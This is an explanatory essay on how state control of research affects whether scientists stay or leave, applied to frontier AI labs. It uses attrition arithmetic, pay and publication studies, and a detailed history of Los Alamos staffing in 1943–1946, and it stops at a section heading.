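# Whether scientists stay or leave when the state takes control of their work: historical evidence and the case of AI laboratories

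## What state control of research means and how departures are measured

State control of research is any arrangement in which a government decides what researchers work on, who may do the work or who may see it. The government need not own the laboratory. In the twentieth century the United States and the Soviet Union both directed much of their physics and weapons science this way. Some of the scientists left as soon as they could, and others stayed for their whole careers. Staff could face the same choice at a frontier AI lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A government that took over such a company would get its buildings and computers, but it would keep the researchers only if they chose to stay or had no way to leave.

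### Forms of state control

Governments often combine several forms of control, so any ranking from weak to strong is rough. The weakest is the contract, in which a government buys research or a product and sets conditions, such as who may use the product and for what. A researcher at the company keeps the same employer, salary, shares and legal rights, and may notice little beyond a new project and some reporting deadlines. But the use of the work can change a great deal, and that alone can cause conflict, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over limits on military use.

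Classification affects researchers' daily work more. Only people with a security clearance, which the government grants, may see or discuss classified work. Investigators ask applicants about foreign relatives, debts and drug use. Cleared researchers typically work in a guarded building, leave their phones outside and cannot explain their job at home. Their pay need not fall, since their employer can stay private, but they lose some rights. Disclosure can be a crime, officials review manuscripts before publication, and the duty of secrecy continues after the job ends. A scientist who has spent ten years producing secret results also has less to show the next employer. In the United States, extending classification to privately funded AI papers would probably face a First Amendment challenge, because courts there rarely let the government forbid speech in advance.

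A government can also decide who may do the work. It may demand citizenship or a clearance, or require a license before a foreign colleague sees controlled technology. US law treats such a disclosure, even inside the United States, as an export to the colleague's home country and calls it a deemed export. Citizens with clearances can work much as before, but excluded colleagues may lose their jobs and sometimes their right to live in the country, since many work visas depend on the employer. In the thought experiment *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of such a lab, expects clearance rules to split the workforce and put up barriers between teams. A count of departures that doesn't separate people forced out by such rules from people who quit in protest will exaggerate the protest.

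A state can compel work by compelling the company or the person. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require firms to accept defense orders and put them first, but this priority power does not cover employment contracts. A researcher whose employer receives such an order may be assigned government work at the same salary, but can still resign. Compelling the person removes the right to resign. Britain's Essential Work Order of 1941 forbade the workers it covered to leave their jobs without official permission. The Soviet Union went much further with the sharashka, a prison laboratory where convicted scientists and engineers worked under guard.

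In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site and funds the work, while a university or company runs it and employs the staff. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, where the United States designs its nuclear weapons, are examples. Because the researchers are not civil servants, federal pay scales do not apply to them, and they can resign as any private employee can. But a government department sets the program, many of the staff must follow the rules for classified work, and nobody holds shares in the laboratory that could become valuable.

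The last form is nationalization, the transfer of a company's ownership to the state. For AI staff the first effect would be on pay, because their shares and options would turn into whatever compensation the government offered. If the state then made them ordinary federal employees, they would move to a pay scale that tops out a little under $200,000 a year, lose the right to strike and accept limits on outside income. Congress could exempt them from the pay scale, as it has exempted some financial regulators. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning both companies into national labs if they fail financially. Governments can also buy part of a company. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which Washington holds equity and describes the stakes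 as bids for control, unlike earlier bailouts, which were rescues. A minority stake may leave a researcher's contract unchanged. Ownership gives the state the fullest control over a company but is not necessarily the harshest form for its staff, since civil servants in a state institute can resign, unlike the convicts who worked in a sharashka.

### The position of AI labs in late 2026

In December 2026 the US government owned no frontier AI lab, but it had begun to influence what the labs release and when. An executive order of June 2 created a voluntary program of government testing before release and disclaimed any licensing power. Ten days later an export-control directive temporarily took two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De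 Facto Licensing System* describes the outcome as licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, reached the same view in June. On December 3 company leaders agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, though Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the agreement as nonbinding. Congress is considering stronger measures, including a bill that would place government evaluators inside the companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Observers often call this pattern "soft nationalization," meaning that government control grows gradually, through many separate powers, while the labs remain privately owned.

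The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* judges that soft nationalization has already started in the United States and that formal nationalization is not close. It expects three stages. The government first learns what the labs are doing, through reporting rules and tests of new models. It then makes its permission conditional, with a say over risky deployments and over who gets access. Finally, it draws the labs into its own operations, with classified development and secure sites. Seizure becomes a serious option only if all this fails or there is a crisis, for example if a rival state makes a breakthrough or officials learn of a major training run too late. The article expects gradual control partly because a takeover would raise disputes over compensation, intellectual property and the constitution that would take a long time to settle, and because a government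 can get most of what it wants without owning the labs.

That is a forecast, and it depends on how alarmed officials become. A government convinced that AI threatened the nation's survival would care much less about share prices and lawsuits. If the forecast is right, it matters for departures, because clearances and secure sites completely change a researcher's working day, while reporting rules barely affect it. Someone who would resign on the day of a seizure may stay through a dozen smaller steps because no single step seems serious enough to give up a career over. The terms of state control may also be hard to find out. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had still not published its testing framework and that it was unclear who had access to it.

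### Exit and voice

A researcher who dislikes the new terms can leave, or can stay and try to change them. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Voice includes anything from talking to a manager to writing an open letter or refusing to do a particular task.

Exit and voice affect each other. When leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and the organization loses its best critics. In Hirschman's example, the Nigerian railway's most demanding customers had switched to trucks, so managers faced little pressure and the service stayed bad. If nobody can leave, managers can ignore complaints with few consequences. Voice carries the most weight when the people complaining could leave but have not yet done so. A collective exit threat, in which a group of employees announce that they will quit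 unless a decision changes, relies on this. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is an attachment that makes people put off leaving, which gives voice time to work.

State control changes how difficult or risky it is for researchers to leave or to object. Researchers whose work is classified can still resign, but they cannot tell the public what they object to. In the sharashkas, the Soviet prison laboratories, researchers could not leave, and objecting was dangerous.

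### The attrition rate

Personnel records capture departures far better than they capture objections by staff. The standard measure of departures is the attrition rate, the number of employees who leave in a year divided by the average number employed that year. A laboratory that averages 2,000 staff and loses 120 in a year has an attrition rate of 120 ÷ 2,000, or 6%.

Small differences in the rate add up. If everyone in a starting group runs the same risk of leaving each year, and *a* is the attrition rate, the share still there after *n* years is

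(1 − *a*)ⁿ

At an annual departure rate of 6%, about 73% of the group (0.94⁵) remains after five years, and half has left after about eleven years. At 15%, about 44% (0.85⁵) remains after five years, and half has left after a little over four. New hires often leave sooner than veterans, and when they do, more of the original group remains than the formula predicts, because it assumes everyone is equally likely to leave.

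Growth also distorts the figure, which matters for AI companies. If a lab grows steadily from 1,000 people to 3,000 in a year, its average staff is 2,000, and 120 departures again make 6%. But if all 120 came from the original 1,000, then 12% of the people who were there in January have left.

The bigger problem is that the rate counts every leaver the same. Ten more departures on top of the 120 would raise it from 6% to 6.5%, a change most managers would put down to chance. But if those ten are half of the twenty people a project depends on, the project may stop. If departures fell at random across the laboratory at 6% a year, the chance of losing ten or more of a given twenty would be less than one in ten million, so a cluster like that nearly always has a cause. A historian needs names and team lists, not just annual totals, to find such a cluster.

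jhallard imagines the damage to a coerced AI lab starting on an even smaller scale, with three or four key people leaving within a month, probably senior researchers in alignment (the work of making models behave as intended). In a staff of 2,000, four people are 0.2%. In the same scenario the lab slows down before anyone resigns: employees stop working late, write defensive memos and take twice as long as usual over the government's task. The scenario is invented and proves nothing about how often this happens. It does describe a response that is neither exit nor open voice, and that no attrition figure would pick up.

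### From departures to causes

If the attrition rate rises after a government takes control, something else happening at the same time may have driven people out. States tend to tighten or loosen control of science when much else is changing too, such as when wars begin or end, or budgets grow or shrink sharply. At an AI company, a takeover might coincide with a fall in the share price or a rival's hiring spree. The usual way to account for this is to compare the controlled lab with a similar private one. If attrition rises from 6% to 15% at the controlled lab and from 6% to 11% at the private one, five of the nine percentage points probably reflect conditions common to both, which leaves four for state control. This works only if attrition at the two labs would otherwise have changed by the same amount and neither lab affects the other. That is hard to believe with so few frontier labs,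 because people leaving the controlled lab would apply to the private one, whose own staff might wonder whether the state would take over their lab next.

Attrition figures also omit everyone who never joined. If the laboratory of 2,000 used to replace its 120 leavers each year but, under state control, only 60 suitable people a year accept an offer, its staff will fall to about 1,730 after five years even if attrition stays at 6%. The missing recruits may be those with the strongest objections or the best offers elsewhere. Long-established secret laboratories are therefore a risky guide to what would happen at an AI company. Their staff knew the terms when they applied, so low attrition is to be expected. The staff of a frontier AI lab joined a private company, and a takeover would impose terms they had not agreed to.

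What people say they would do, their stated preference, can differ from what they actually do, their revealed preference. Signing a letter is easier than giving up a salary, unvested shares and a team, so surveys and threats will often overstate how many would go. They can also understate it, since a researcher who fears losing a clearance may tell a surveyor nothing and resign the next month. Staying doesn't necessarily show approval of the new management either, because a researcher's visa may depend on the job. And when managers give in to a collective exit threat, nobody has to quit, so that year's attrition rate can look the same as if no one had objected.

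## Why researchers stay or leave: pay, freedom, mission and outside options

Economists usually treat the decision to leave a job as a comparison of two packages. A researcher stays if

W + V ≥ O − C

W, V, O and C are yearly averages over the next few years. W is pay, including any shares that vest (become the employee's to keep) in that time. V is the pay cut the researcher would accept to keep everything else about the job, such as the choice of problems, the colleagues, the equipment and belief in the purpose. V is negative if the researcher would want extra pay to put up with these things. O is the outside option, the value of the researcher's best alternative, including both its pay and its other features. C is the cost of moving, which might include a house sale, a partner's job or a new visa.

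On its own, the rule can explain any departure after the fact by assuming that V was low, so it is useful only where someone has measured V separately or where a policy clearly raises or lowers one of the terms.

### How state control changes each term

Federal salaries would cut pay for most frontier AI researchers, and their shares would stop growing in value after nationalization. Unvested shares are a large part of why people stay at a private lab, since anyone who quits forfeits them. If the state cancels the shares, employees lose that reason to stay. If it buys everyone out in cash on the day of the takeover, employees keep the money whether they stay or go, and some will be rich enough to stop caring about their salary. Generous compensation could therefore speed up departures. A stock-market listing has a similar effect once staff are free to sell. Anthropic began that process on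 October 26, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs before it can sell shares to the US public.

State control lowers V through bans on publishing, slower work and clearance checks. A clearance can take many months, and a researcher waiting for one may be locked out of a project they started. Some evidence on slower work comes from universities. In *Does new public management repel talent?*, Schubert, Kroll and colleagues (2025) asked faculty at leading German technical universities to choose between hypothetical jobs. Faculty were less likely to choose jobs with administrative burdens or heavy pressure to raise outside funding. These are stated preferences, so they probably overstate how many would resign over paperwork.

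V can also rise, because some people would find more purpose in working for their country, especially in a war, though others might find the same work intolerable. Unique equipment also helps the state keep researchers. A nuclear weapons designer who leaves Los Alamos has almost nowhere else to design nuclear weapons, whereas an AI researcher can do much the same work at a rival lab, as long as a rival with large computing clusters remains private. If the government took over every such lab, the outside options would shrink to universities, smaller companies and foreign labs.

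Secrecy reduces researchers' outside options more gradually, because employers use publications to find talent. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) measured how publication affects hiring, using data from ICLR, a leading AI conference that releases its referee reports even for papers it rejects. Among about 18,000 first-time submitters, it compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar backgrounds and referee ratings. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology firms by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. A famous researcher can probably manage without another paper, but a junior one loses more with every year of classified work, and so has a reason to leave early if they have doubts about state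 control.

### What scientists will pay for the freedom to publish

Economists have priced the freedom to publish more carefully than most other parts of V. The obvious method is to compare the pay of scientists who may publish with the pay of those who may not. It fails because the ablest scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Scott Stern got round this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing job offers made to the same person. He surveyed postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had received several offers before accepting one. In simplified form, he estimated

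ln(wage offered to researcher *i* by employer *j*) = αᵢ + β × Sᵢⱼ + error

S measures how far the employer lets its scientists take part in open science, for example by publishing. The term αᵢ accounts for whatever stays the same across one person's offers, including ability. Stern found that β was negative, meaning that the same biologist got lower offers from employers that were friendlier to science. Offers for jobs that allowed publishing were lower by roughly a fifth to a quarter. A the plain comparison across people, without αᵢ, would not have shown this.

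That discount is an average from one labor market, and individuals may differ widely from it. In Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach's *The Price of Silence*, 1,400 junior life scientists named the lowest salary they would accept from firms that differed only in their publishing rules. The gap between a person's answers is the price that person puts on publishing. Sauermann and Roach later put the question to more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014) reported that some would not give up publishing at virtually any price, while over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay.

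This fits an earlier survey of over 400 PhD students, reported in *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010). The title refers to a desire for independence, publication and recognition from peers, along with an interest in basic research. Students who preferred industry had less of this taste and cared more about salary and access to resources.

Frontier AI labs hire largely from the group that minds secrecy least, and they already keep many of their important results to themselves, so a publishing ban alone would probably drive out fewer of their staff than Stern's discount suggests. But if these people care more about salary than academics do, a federal pay scale would hit them harder. In *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (2011), an earlier version of the work, Sauermann and Roach found that abler scientists expected higher pay whatever the publishing rules and wanted a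 larger premium to give up publishing. So a government that imposed secrecy would have to pay the largest premium to the people it most wanted to keep.

These surveys all cover people about to start a career. The best evidence on what working AI researchers do comes from a dataset that links the publications of 42,000 of them to US Census earnings records. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) compared academics who moved to industry with academics who moved to another university. Three years later, moving to industry was associated with about 65% fewer papers and 63% higher earnings. The earnings premium for scientists in general was 23%. AI researchers have been willing to publish less in return for a better overall package. But the data can't separate the pay they needed to make up for publishing less from the appeal of better computers or more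 interesting problems.

### Government pay and frontier lab pay

The general federal pay scale is capped at $197,200 in 2026. The cap does not apply to contractor-operated laboratories, but experienced scientists there commonly earn similar salaries, roughly $150,000 to $250,000. Procurement law separately limits how much of each employee's pay a contractor can charge to the government. That limit was about $671,000 for 2025, although agencies may make exceptions for scientists and engineers, and the company can pay anything above the limit itself.

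Frontier labs pay far more than the federal government does. OpenAI's London office spent an average of about $3 million per employee in 2025, some fifteen times the federal pay ceiling. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) takes the figure from the company's accounts, which covered an average of 110 employees. Salaries made up £87 million of the total and shares £168 million, according to *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report. Salary alone therefore averaged about £790,000, or a little over $1 million. Even an employee who thought the shares worthless would take a pay cut of around 80% on moving to the top of the federal scale.

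The office also employs sales, marketing and government-affairs staff, and the highest pay goes to AI researchers, so many employees must get less than the £2.3 million average and some researchers far more. *Why sky high pay for AI researchers is bad for the future* cites a reported Meta offer to one researcher of $250 million over four years. The figures for share awards are also accounting values, and what staff eventually receive depends on the share price.

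Pay has only recently reached this level. In the Census data, an AI researcher at the 99th percentile of industry earnings made $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, compared with $392,000 for one at the 99th percentile in universities. After adjusting for inflation, the average employee in OpenAI's London office cost more in 2025 than the 99th-percentile industry researcher earned in 2021. The London average was £1.1 million in 2024. If a government matched the labs' pay on the day of a takeover, its offer could be badly out of date within a year or two.

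### Illustration: two researchers after a takeover

Suppose the government nationalizes a lab where two researchers work, cancels its shares and pays everyone $200,000 a year. The first researcher is senior, sold $30 million of shares years ago and joined the lab because of its mission. The second is two years into a career and, before the takeover, had a salary of $500,000 and unvested shares worth $1 million a year. The figures are invented, and the table gives them in millions of dollars a year.

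| Case | Pay (W) | Other features (V) | Outside option less cost of moving (O − C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, before the takeover | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | Stays |
| Senior, after, supports the project | 0.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | Stays |
| Senior, after, opposes the project | 0.2 | −1.0 | 4.5 | Leaves |
| Senior, after, opposes it, old pay restored | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.5 | Leaves |
| Junior, before the takeover | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | Stays |
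| Junior, after | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | Leaves |
| Junior, after, old pay restored | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | Stays |

The senior researcher's decision depends almost entirely on what they think of the project. If they support it, they would stay even if their pay were cut by 93%. If they oppose it, the government would have to offer $5.5 million a year, nearly twice their old pay, to keep them. Wealth makes supporters willing to accept a larger pay cut and opponents demand a larger raise, because another million dollars changes little in a rich person's life and so does little to outweigh a strong feeling about the work.

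The junior researcher would stay for $1.1 million a year, less than they earned before. But suppose they stay for three years and publish nothing, and their outside option falls from $1.7 million to $0.7 million. With a moving cost of $0.3 million, O − C is now $0.4 million, and they would stay even on the federal salary, because 0.2 + 0.3 is more than 0.4. Personnel records would list them as retained, though they might well have left if they had foreseen the drop.

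### Who leaves first

The people who leave first are those with the smallest margin, the amount by which W + V exceeds O − C. Researchers with excellent outside options don't necessarily have small margins in a private lab, because the lab raises their pay to match rival offers. A flat pay scale ends that matching. If everyone is paid $200,000, someone who earned $3 million loses $2.8 million a year, while someone who earned $400,000 loses $200,000. The higher earner's outside offers are as large as before, so their margin disappears first unless they also get unusual satisfaction from government work.

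Past moves from universities to industry show a similar order. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) covers about 60,700 AI researchers, of whom 8% had moved from academia into industry. The movers had higher publication totals and more citations per paper than both those who had stayed in universities and those who had always worked in companies. Universities may have lost these more productive researchers because firms sought them out or because they were the most eager to leave.

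Youth matters as well as talent. In the data of Akcigit and colleagues, researchers under 30 left academia at a higher rate than older ones, possibly because they have fewer ties to a place and more years to benefit from higher pay. The first people to leave a nationalized lab might therefore include many promising junior researchers who are unknown outside it, as well as a few famous ones.

A strong outside offer does not always lead people to leave, though. *Matching or Clashing* (Dreier, Goethner and Lawson, 2025) surveyed 469 academic scientists in the German state of Thuringia and checked where they were three and a half years later. Those who wanted to move to industry and had a job offer from a firm were the most likely to have left. Those who had an offer but did not want to leave were the least likely, even compared with people who had neither. I would be cautious about that last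 result because it appears only after a statistical correction for unobserved traits that attract offers. Without that correction, the same group appears the most likely to leave.

The finding still suggests why people might leave quickly after a takeover. Many of the best people at a private lab already get messages from recruiters and ignore them because they like where they are. If state control takes away their wish to stay, they already have offers to pursue. The first departures also lower V for those who remain, because they have lost good colleagues, and some may decide to leave as a group.

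### Whether money alone could hold them

Paying everyone at a 2,000-person lab the London average of about $3 million would cost some $6 billion a year. The federal government could afford that in an emergency, so the obstacles are mainly legal and political. Congress would have to accept AI researchers earning many times the president's salary.

Such pay would probably keep a good part of the staff, including people like the junior researcher in the illustration, who have mild objections and small savings. One sign of this is the third of industry-bound PhD candidates who would give up publishing without extra pay. It would work less well on people who already have enough money. A fixed salary also does not replace the chance that a private lab's shares will multiply in value, which a rival can still offer.

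Higher industry pay draws some AI researchers out of universities, but most stay. Between about 2010 and 2021, as industry pay soared, the share of academic AI researchers moving to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. Despite this large increase, more than 96% still stayed in universities each year. Many of them never had a million-dollar offer, so their staying is weaker evidence of devotion to science than it might seem. Some could also earn industry money without resigning, and Akcigit and colleagues found that AI academics drew a growing share of their income from second jobs. Federal limits on outside income would rule out much of this extra work.

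The largest uncertainty is whether higher pay would keep researchers on a project they believe is wrong. Stern, Sauermann and Roach estimated how much pay would make up for losing the freedom to publish, but none of them studied objections of conscience. Publishing is often a career asset as well as a principle, and money can compensate for the loss of a career asset. Some researchers may leave a project they believe is wrong even when offered enough to keep their colleagues.

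## The Manhattan Project: recruitment, departures in 1945 and 1946, and rebuilding

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Its scientists designed the bombs at Los Alamos, a secret laboratory on an isolated mesa in New Mexico. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory from 1943. About 3,000 people did technical work there when the war ended. A year later the number was about 1,200, and all eight leaders of the technical divisions had left. By 1954 the laboratory again employed 3,000 people.

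### Recruiting civilians for an Army laboratory

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, first wanted the scientists to serve as Army officers, but some of the physicists Oppenheimer most wanted would not come on those terms. Groves and James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior science adviser to the government, offered a compromise in *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943). At first the laboratory would be civilian, under a contract between the War Department and the University of California. Once dangerous large-scale work began, no earlier than January 1944, officers would make up the scientific staff, but nobody who had joined as a civilian would have to accept a commission. Oppenheimer could show the letter to people he was trying to recruit. Robert Bacher, a physicist from Cornell University, joined on the condition that his letter of acceptance would count as his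 resignation on the day the laboratory became military. The Army never made the change, so the civilian scientists worked for the university throughout the war, while the Army guarded the site and ran the town around it.

Oppenheimer filled the senior posts largely with people he or his colleagues already knew. Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart* lists the first group leaders, who included Robert Serber, Oppenheimer's former assistant at Berkeley, and Edward Teller, who had joined Oppenheimer's summer study of bomb design there in 1942. Later recruits came the same way. In 1944 William Parsons, the Navy officer in charge of ordnance at Los Alamos, sent for Norris Bradbury, a Stanford physicist and naval reservist who had worked for him in Virginia. *Norris Bradbury, the man who made Los Alamos* (Bartman, 2024) recounts that Parsons asked Bradbury to join rather than ordering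 him to, but Bradbury felt that a man in uniform should not argue about his posting.

Pay had little to do with why scientists joined Los Alamos. The laboratory hired people on the principle that they should neither gain nor lose financially by coming, and government rules held salaries down. Many of the scientists came because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The draft gave younger men another reason to join and stay. Groves and Conant promised that the War Department would treat the staff much like other civilian war researchers when it decided on deferments, so a young man who quit risked being drafted. Wartime limits on changing jobs also discouraged people from leaving. Many of the staff were already soldiers, who lived in barracks and could not resign. The Army assigned drafted students and technicians to the Special Engineer Detachment, which had about 1,600 members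 at Los Alamos by the end of the war.

### Two wartime departures

The argument over secrecy continued after the compromise on civilian status. Groves insisted on compartmentalization, under which people at each site knew only about their own part of the work. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse whom Oppenheimer had made his deputy, resigned over this on April 26, 1943, telling Oppenheimer that the policy meant doing the job "with three hands tied behind your back." Oppenheimer never managed to replace him. The next month Oppenheimer started a weekly meeting where the scientific staff could discuss the work of the whole laboratory. Groves considered it a security risk but allowed it to protect morale, as long as nobody discussed other sites or production schedules. Condon went to Berkeley and spent the rest of the war as a consultant to the project on uranium separation, according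 to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Edward Condon*.

The best-known scientist to leave during the war was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission in early 1944. *Rotblat Account* dates his doubts to that March, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Toward the end of the year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, and he asked to go home. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

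Rotblat first told this story in print in 1985, and there is some doubt about it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed him out. Groves was quarreling with them over French scientists on the project who wanted to visit their old boss, a known Communist, in liberated Paris. The head of the British mission found it convenient to be rid of anyone who wasn't British, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Rotblat had also stayed for about eight months after the remark that shocked him. None of this makes his convictions less real, but diplomatic convenience may have been part of the reason he left.

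In a 2005 New York Review of Books article about Rotblat, a writer who had corresponded with him knew of no other scientist who left because the German threat had gone. Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He believed that most had no moral qualms. These are one man's impressions, many of them gathered long afterward. The official reason for his own departure was family worries, which shows that personnel records kept under secrecy can mislead about why scientists left.

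### The departures of 1945 and 1946

The main source for what happened next is the official technical history, *Manhattan District History, Project Y, The Los Alamos Project* (1961), which Truslow and Smith wrote in 1946 and 1947. Ralph Carlisle Smith was by then a division leader at the laboratory, and much of their information came from its new management, so they had reason to be kind to the people who stayed. Still, they are frank that the laboratory came close to collapse, and write that technical work "came practically to a standstill" in the months after the Japanese surrender.

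Truslow and Smith divide the staff of September 1945 into five groups. Academics on leave had jobs to go back to, but the war had ended just as the university year began, and most could not return at once. Other universities, eager to rebuild their physics departments, offered them higher salaries, and many compared offers. Young PhDs had spent nearly their whole careers in government laboratories and were used to the pace and the technical support. Universities, industry and government competed for them on fairly equal terms. Graduate students who had broken off their studies now often had families to support, and they worried both about going back to school and about what would happen if they didn't. Technicians, administrators and clerks often had old employers waiting for them, and the junior ones lived in some of the worst housing. The soldiers mostly wanted to get out of uniform, and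 Truslow and Smith describe the enlisted men's attitude to the laboratory after the war as "complete apathy and indifference."

Oppenheimer announced in October that he was leaving. The division leaders followed within four months.

| Division | Leader | Left | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordnance engineering | J. R. Zacharias | November 1, 1945 | Roger Warner |
| Chemistry and metallurgy | Joseph Kennedy | December 20, 1945 | Eric Jette |
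| Physics (F Division) | Enrico Fermi | December 31, 1945 | John Manley |
| Theoretical physics | Hans Bethe | January 2, 1946 | George Placzek |
| Chemistry and metallurgy | Cyril Smith | January 2, 1946 | Eric Jette |
| Bomb physics ("Gadget") | Robert Bacher | January 15, 1946 | Darol Froman |
| Explosives | George Kistiakowsky | January 17, 1946 | Max Roy |
| Physics (R Division) | Robert Wilson | February 8, 1946 | John Manley |

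All eight went to universities, including Cyril Smith, who had come from a brass company. Six left between December 20 and January 17, around the break between university terms. The laboratory lost its best-known scientists, but nearly all their successors had worked at Los Alamos during the war, often in senior jobs, so they knew the work.

Much of the fall in total numbers was planned. Bradbury, who took over from Oppenheimer in October, told the senior staff that month to expect a workforce about a third of its wartime size. He based the figure on available housing. The site had 488 family homes, which could house about 600 employees if a quarter of the wives also worked there, and dormitories for perhaps 500 single people, for a total of about 1,100 employees. The soldiers had slept in barracks, but the civilians who replaced them would want houses for their families.

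The discharge of the soldiers probably accounts for most of the fall in staff. The machine shops had up to 120 enlisted machinists, and about 30 of them came back as civilians. If a quarter of all 1,600 enlisted men did the same, 1,200 soldiers left permanently, which is two-thirds of the net drop of 1,800. The staff of 1,200 in 1946 would then have included about 400 former soldiers and at most 800 of the roughly 1,400 original civilians. At least 600 civilians, or over 40%, would therefore have left in about a year. This estimate is rough because it applies one department's return rate to the whole laboratory and assumes that Bradbury's figure of 3,000 included the soldiers, as it seems to have done.

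### How Bradbury rebuilt the staff

Bradbury agreed to serve for six months, or until Congress decided who would control atomic energy, and stayed for 25 years. In his October talk he told the senior staff that he could no longer appeal to duty and patriotism to keep people. He said the laboratory was now "just another employer" and would have to compete with others that offered a predictable future, publishable work and better places to live. He promised basic research that did not have to be closely connected with weapons, because he thought good scientists would not stay without it. He also promised to help people find jobs elsewhere. If someone had an outside offer, the laboratory would make one counteroffer and then let them go. He asked group leaders not to leave until they could see how their group's work would continue.

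The laboratory dealt with pay first. Wartime salary rules were still in force, but rival employers were ignoring them, so the laboratory obtained exemptions case by case until a new salary scale took effect in February 1946. Truslow and Smith note that many scientists stayed despite higher offers elsewhere, and attribute this to interesting work, belief that the country needed it, loyalty to the place where many had begun their careers, and the beauty of the surrounding landscape.

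The laboratory made enlisted men a different offer. It would ask the Army to discharge a soldier early if he had done well and agreed to stay for at least six months as a civilian. A considerable number accepted, because the state could offer early discharge, which no private employer could.

Senior scientists who had left could return as paid consultants while keeping their university posts. Truslow and Smith write that some had left with firm convictions about classified work and weapons research, but more thought the work should continue and were willing to help. In August 1946, 57 outsiders, including many consultants, attended a six-day conference on the technical program.

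In September 1945 the laboratory set up a "Los Alamos University," with lectures for junior staff who wanted to finish their degrees. Some 678 people enrolled and 134 earned college credit, but the classes took place during working hours and got in the way of the people trying to rebuild the laboratory.

By the spring of 1946, the laboratory's problem was people who had neither left nor committed to staying. During the war it had promised to pay the moving costs of anyone who went home, whenever they chose to go. People could therefore wait for a better job without losing the payment, and Bradbury later complained that some were doing no work while they waited. In May he announced that the payments would end on September 1, which led people to make up their minds. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Norris Bradbury's Interview*, recorded in 1985, he called this shaking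 the tree. He believed that those who stayed had shown some loyalty, since they could have found jobs elsewhere, though he admitted that some stayed out of necessity.

The Army helped by investing in the town. In January 1946 Groves told Bradbury that the laboratory would stay at Los Alamos for at least the next few years and that he would improve the town's housing, utilities and recreation. The explosives chemist Eugene Eyster recalled in Los Alamos Science (1983), the laboratory's magazine, that a division leader had shown him the first two permanent houses as proof that the place had a future.

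Six of the senior staff wanted to go further. In August 1946 they proposed handing all routine weapons production to the military or to industry, so that Los Alamos could offer a research program broad enough "to attract and hold research personnel of the highest qualifications" (Meade 2016, *The Postwar Laboratory*). That November, Bradbury made a more modest proposal to the incoming Atomic Energy Commission, asking that Los Alamos concentrate on the nuclear parts of the bomb. Most production moved elsewhere over the next few years.

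### Whether the laboratory could still make bombs

In July 1946 the military exploded two atomic bombs among target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in tests called Operation Crossroads. Los Alamos supplied the bombs and the technical direction, which occupied about 150 people, an eighth of its staff, for almost nine months. The laboratory had to pay a premium to get scientists interested. Both bombs worked almost exactly as well as earlier ones of the same type. Truslow and Smith took this as proof that the laboratory could still produce "satisfactory weapons" after losing much of its senior staff.

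The claim is true but narrow. The Bikini bombs were copies of the Nagasaki design. The laboratory had another type that urgently needed testing but decided against using it, partly because a poor result would have brought criticism. Preparing for Bikini also stopped most new weapons engineering. The Army was much less confident than Truslow and Smith. According to the Department of Energy's *Postscript*, so many experienced people had left that the Army concluded Los Alamos had at least temporarily lost the ability to keep implosion bombs, the Nagasaki type, ready for war. The Army turned to the simpler Hiroshima type, which wasted scarce uranium. A laboratory can evidently make a few copies of a known design for a scheduled test without being able to maintain an arsenal.

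### The campaign against military control

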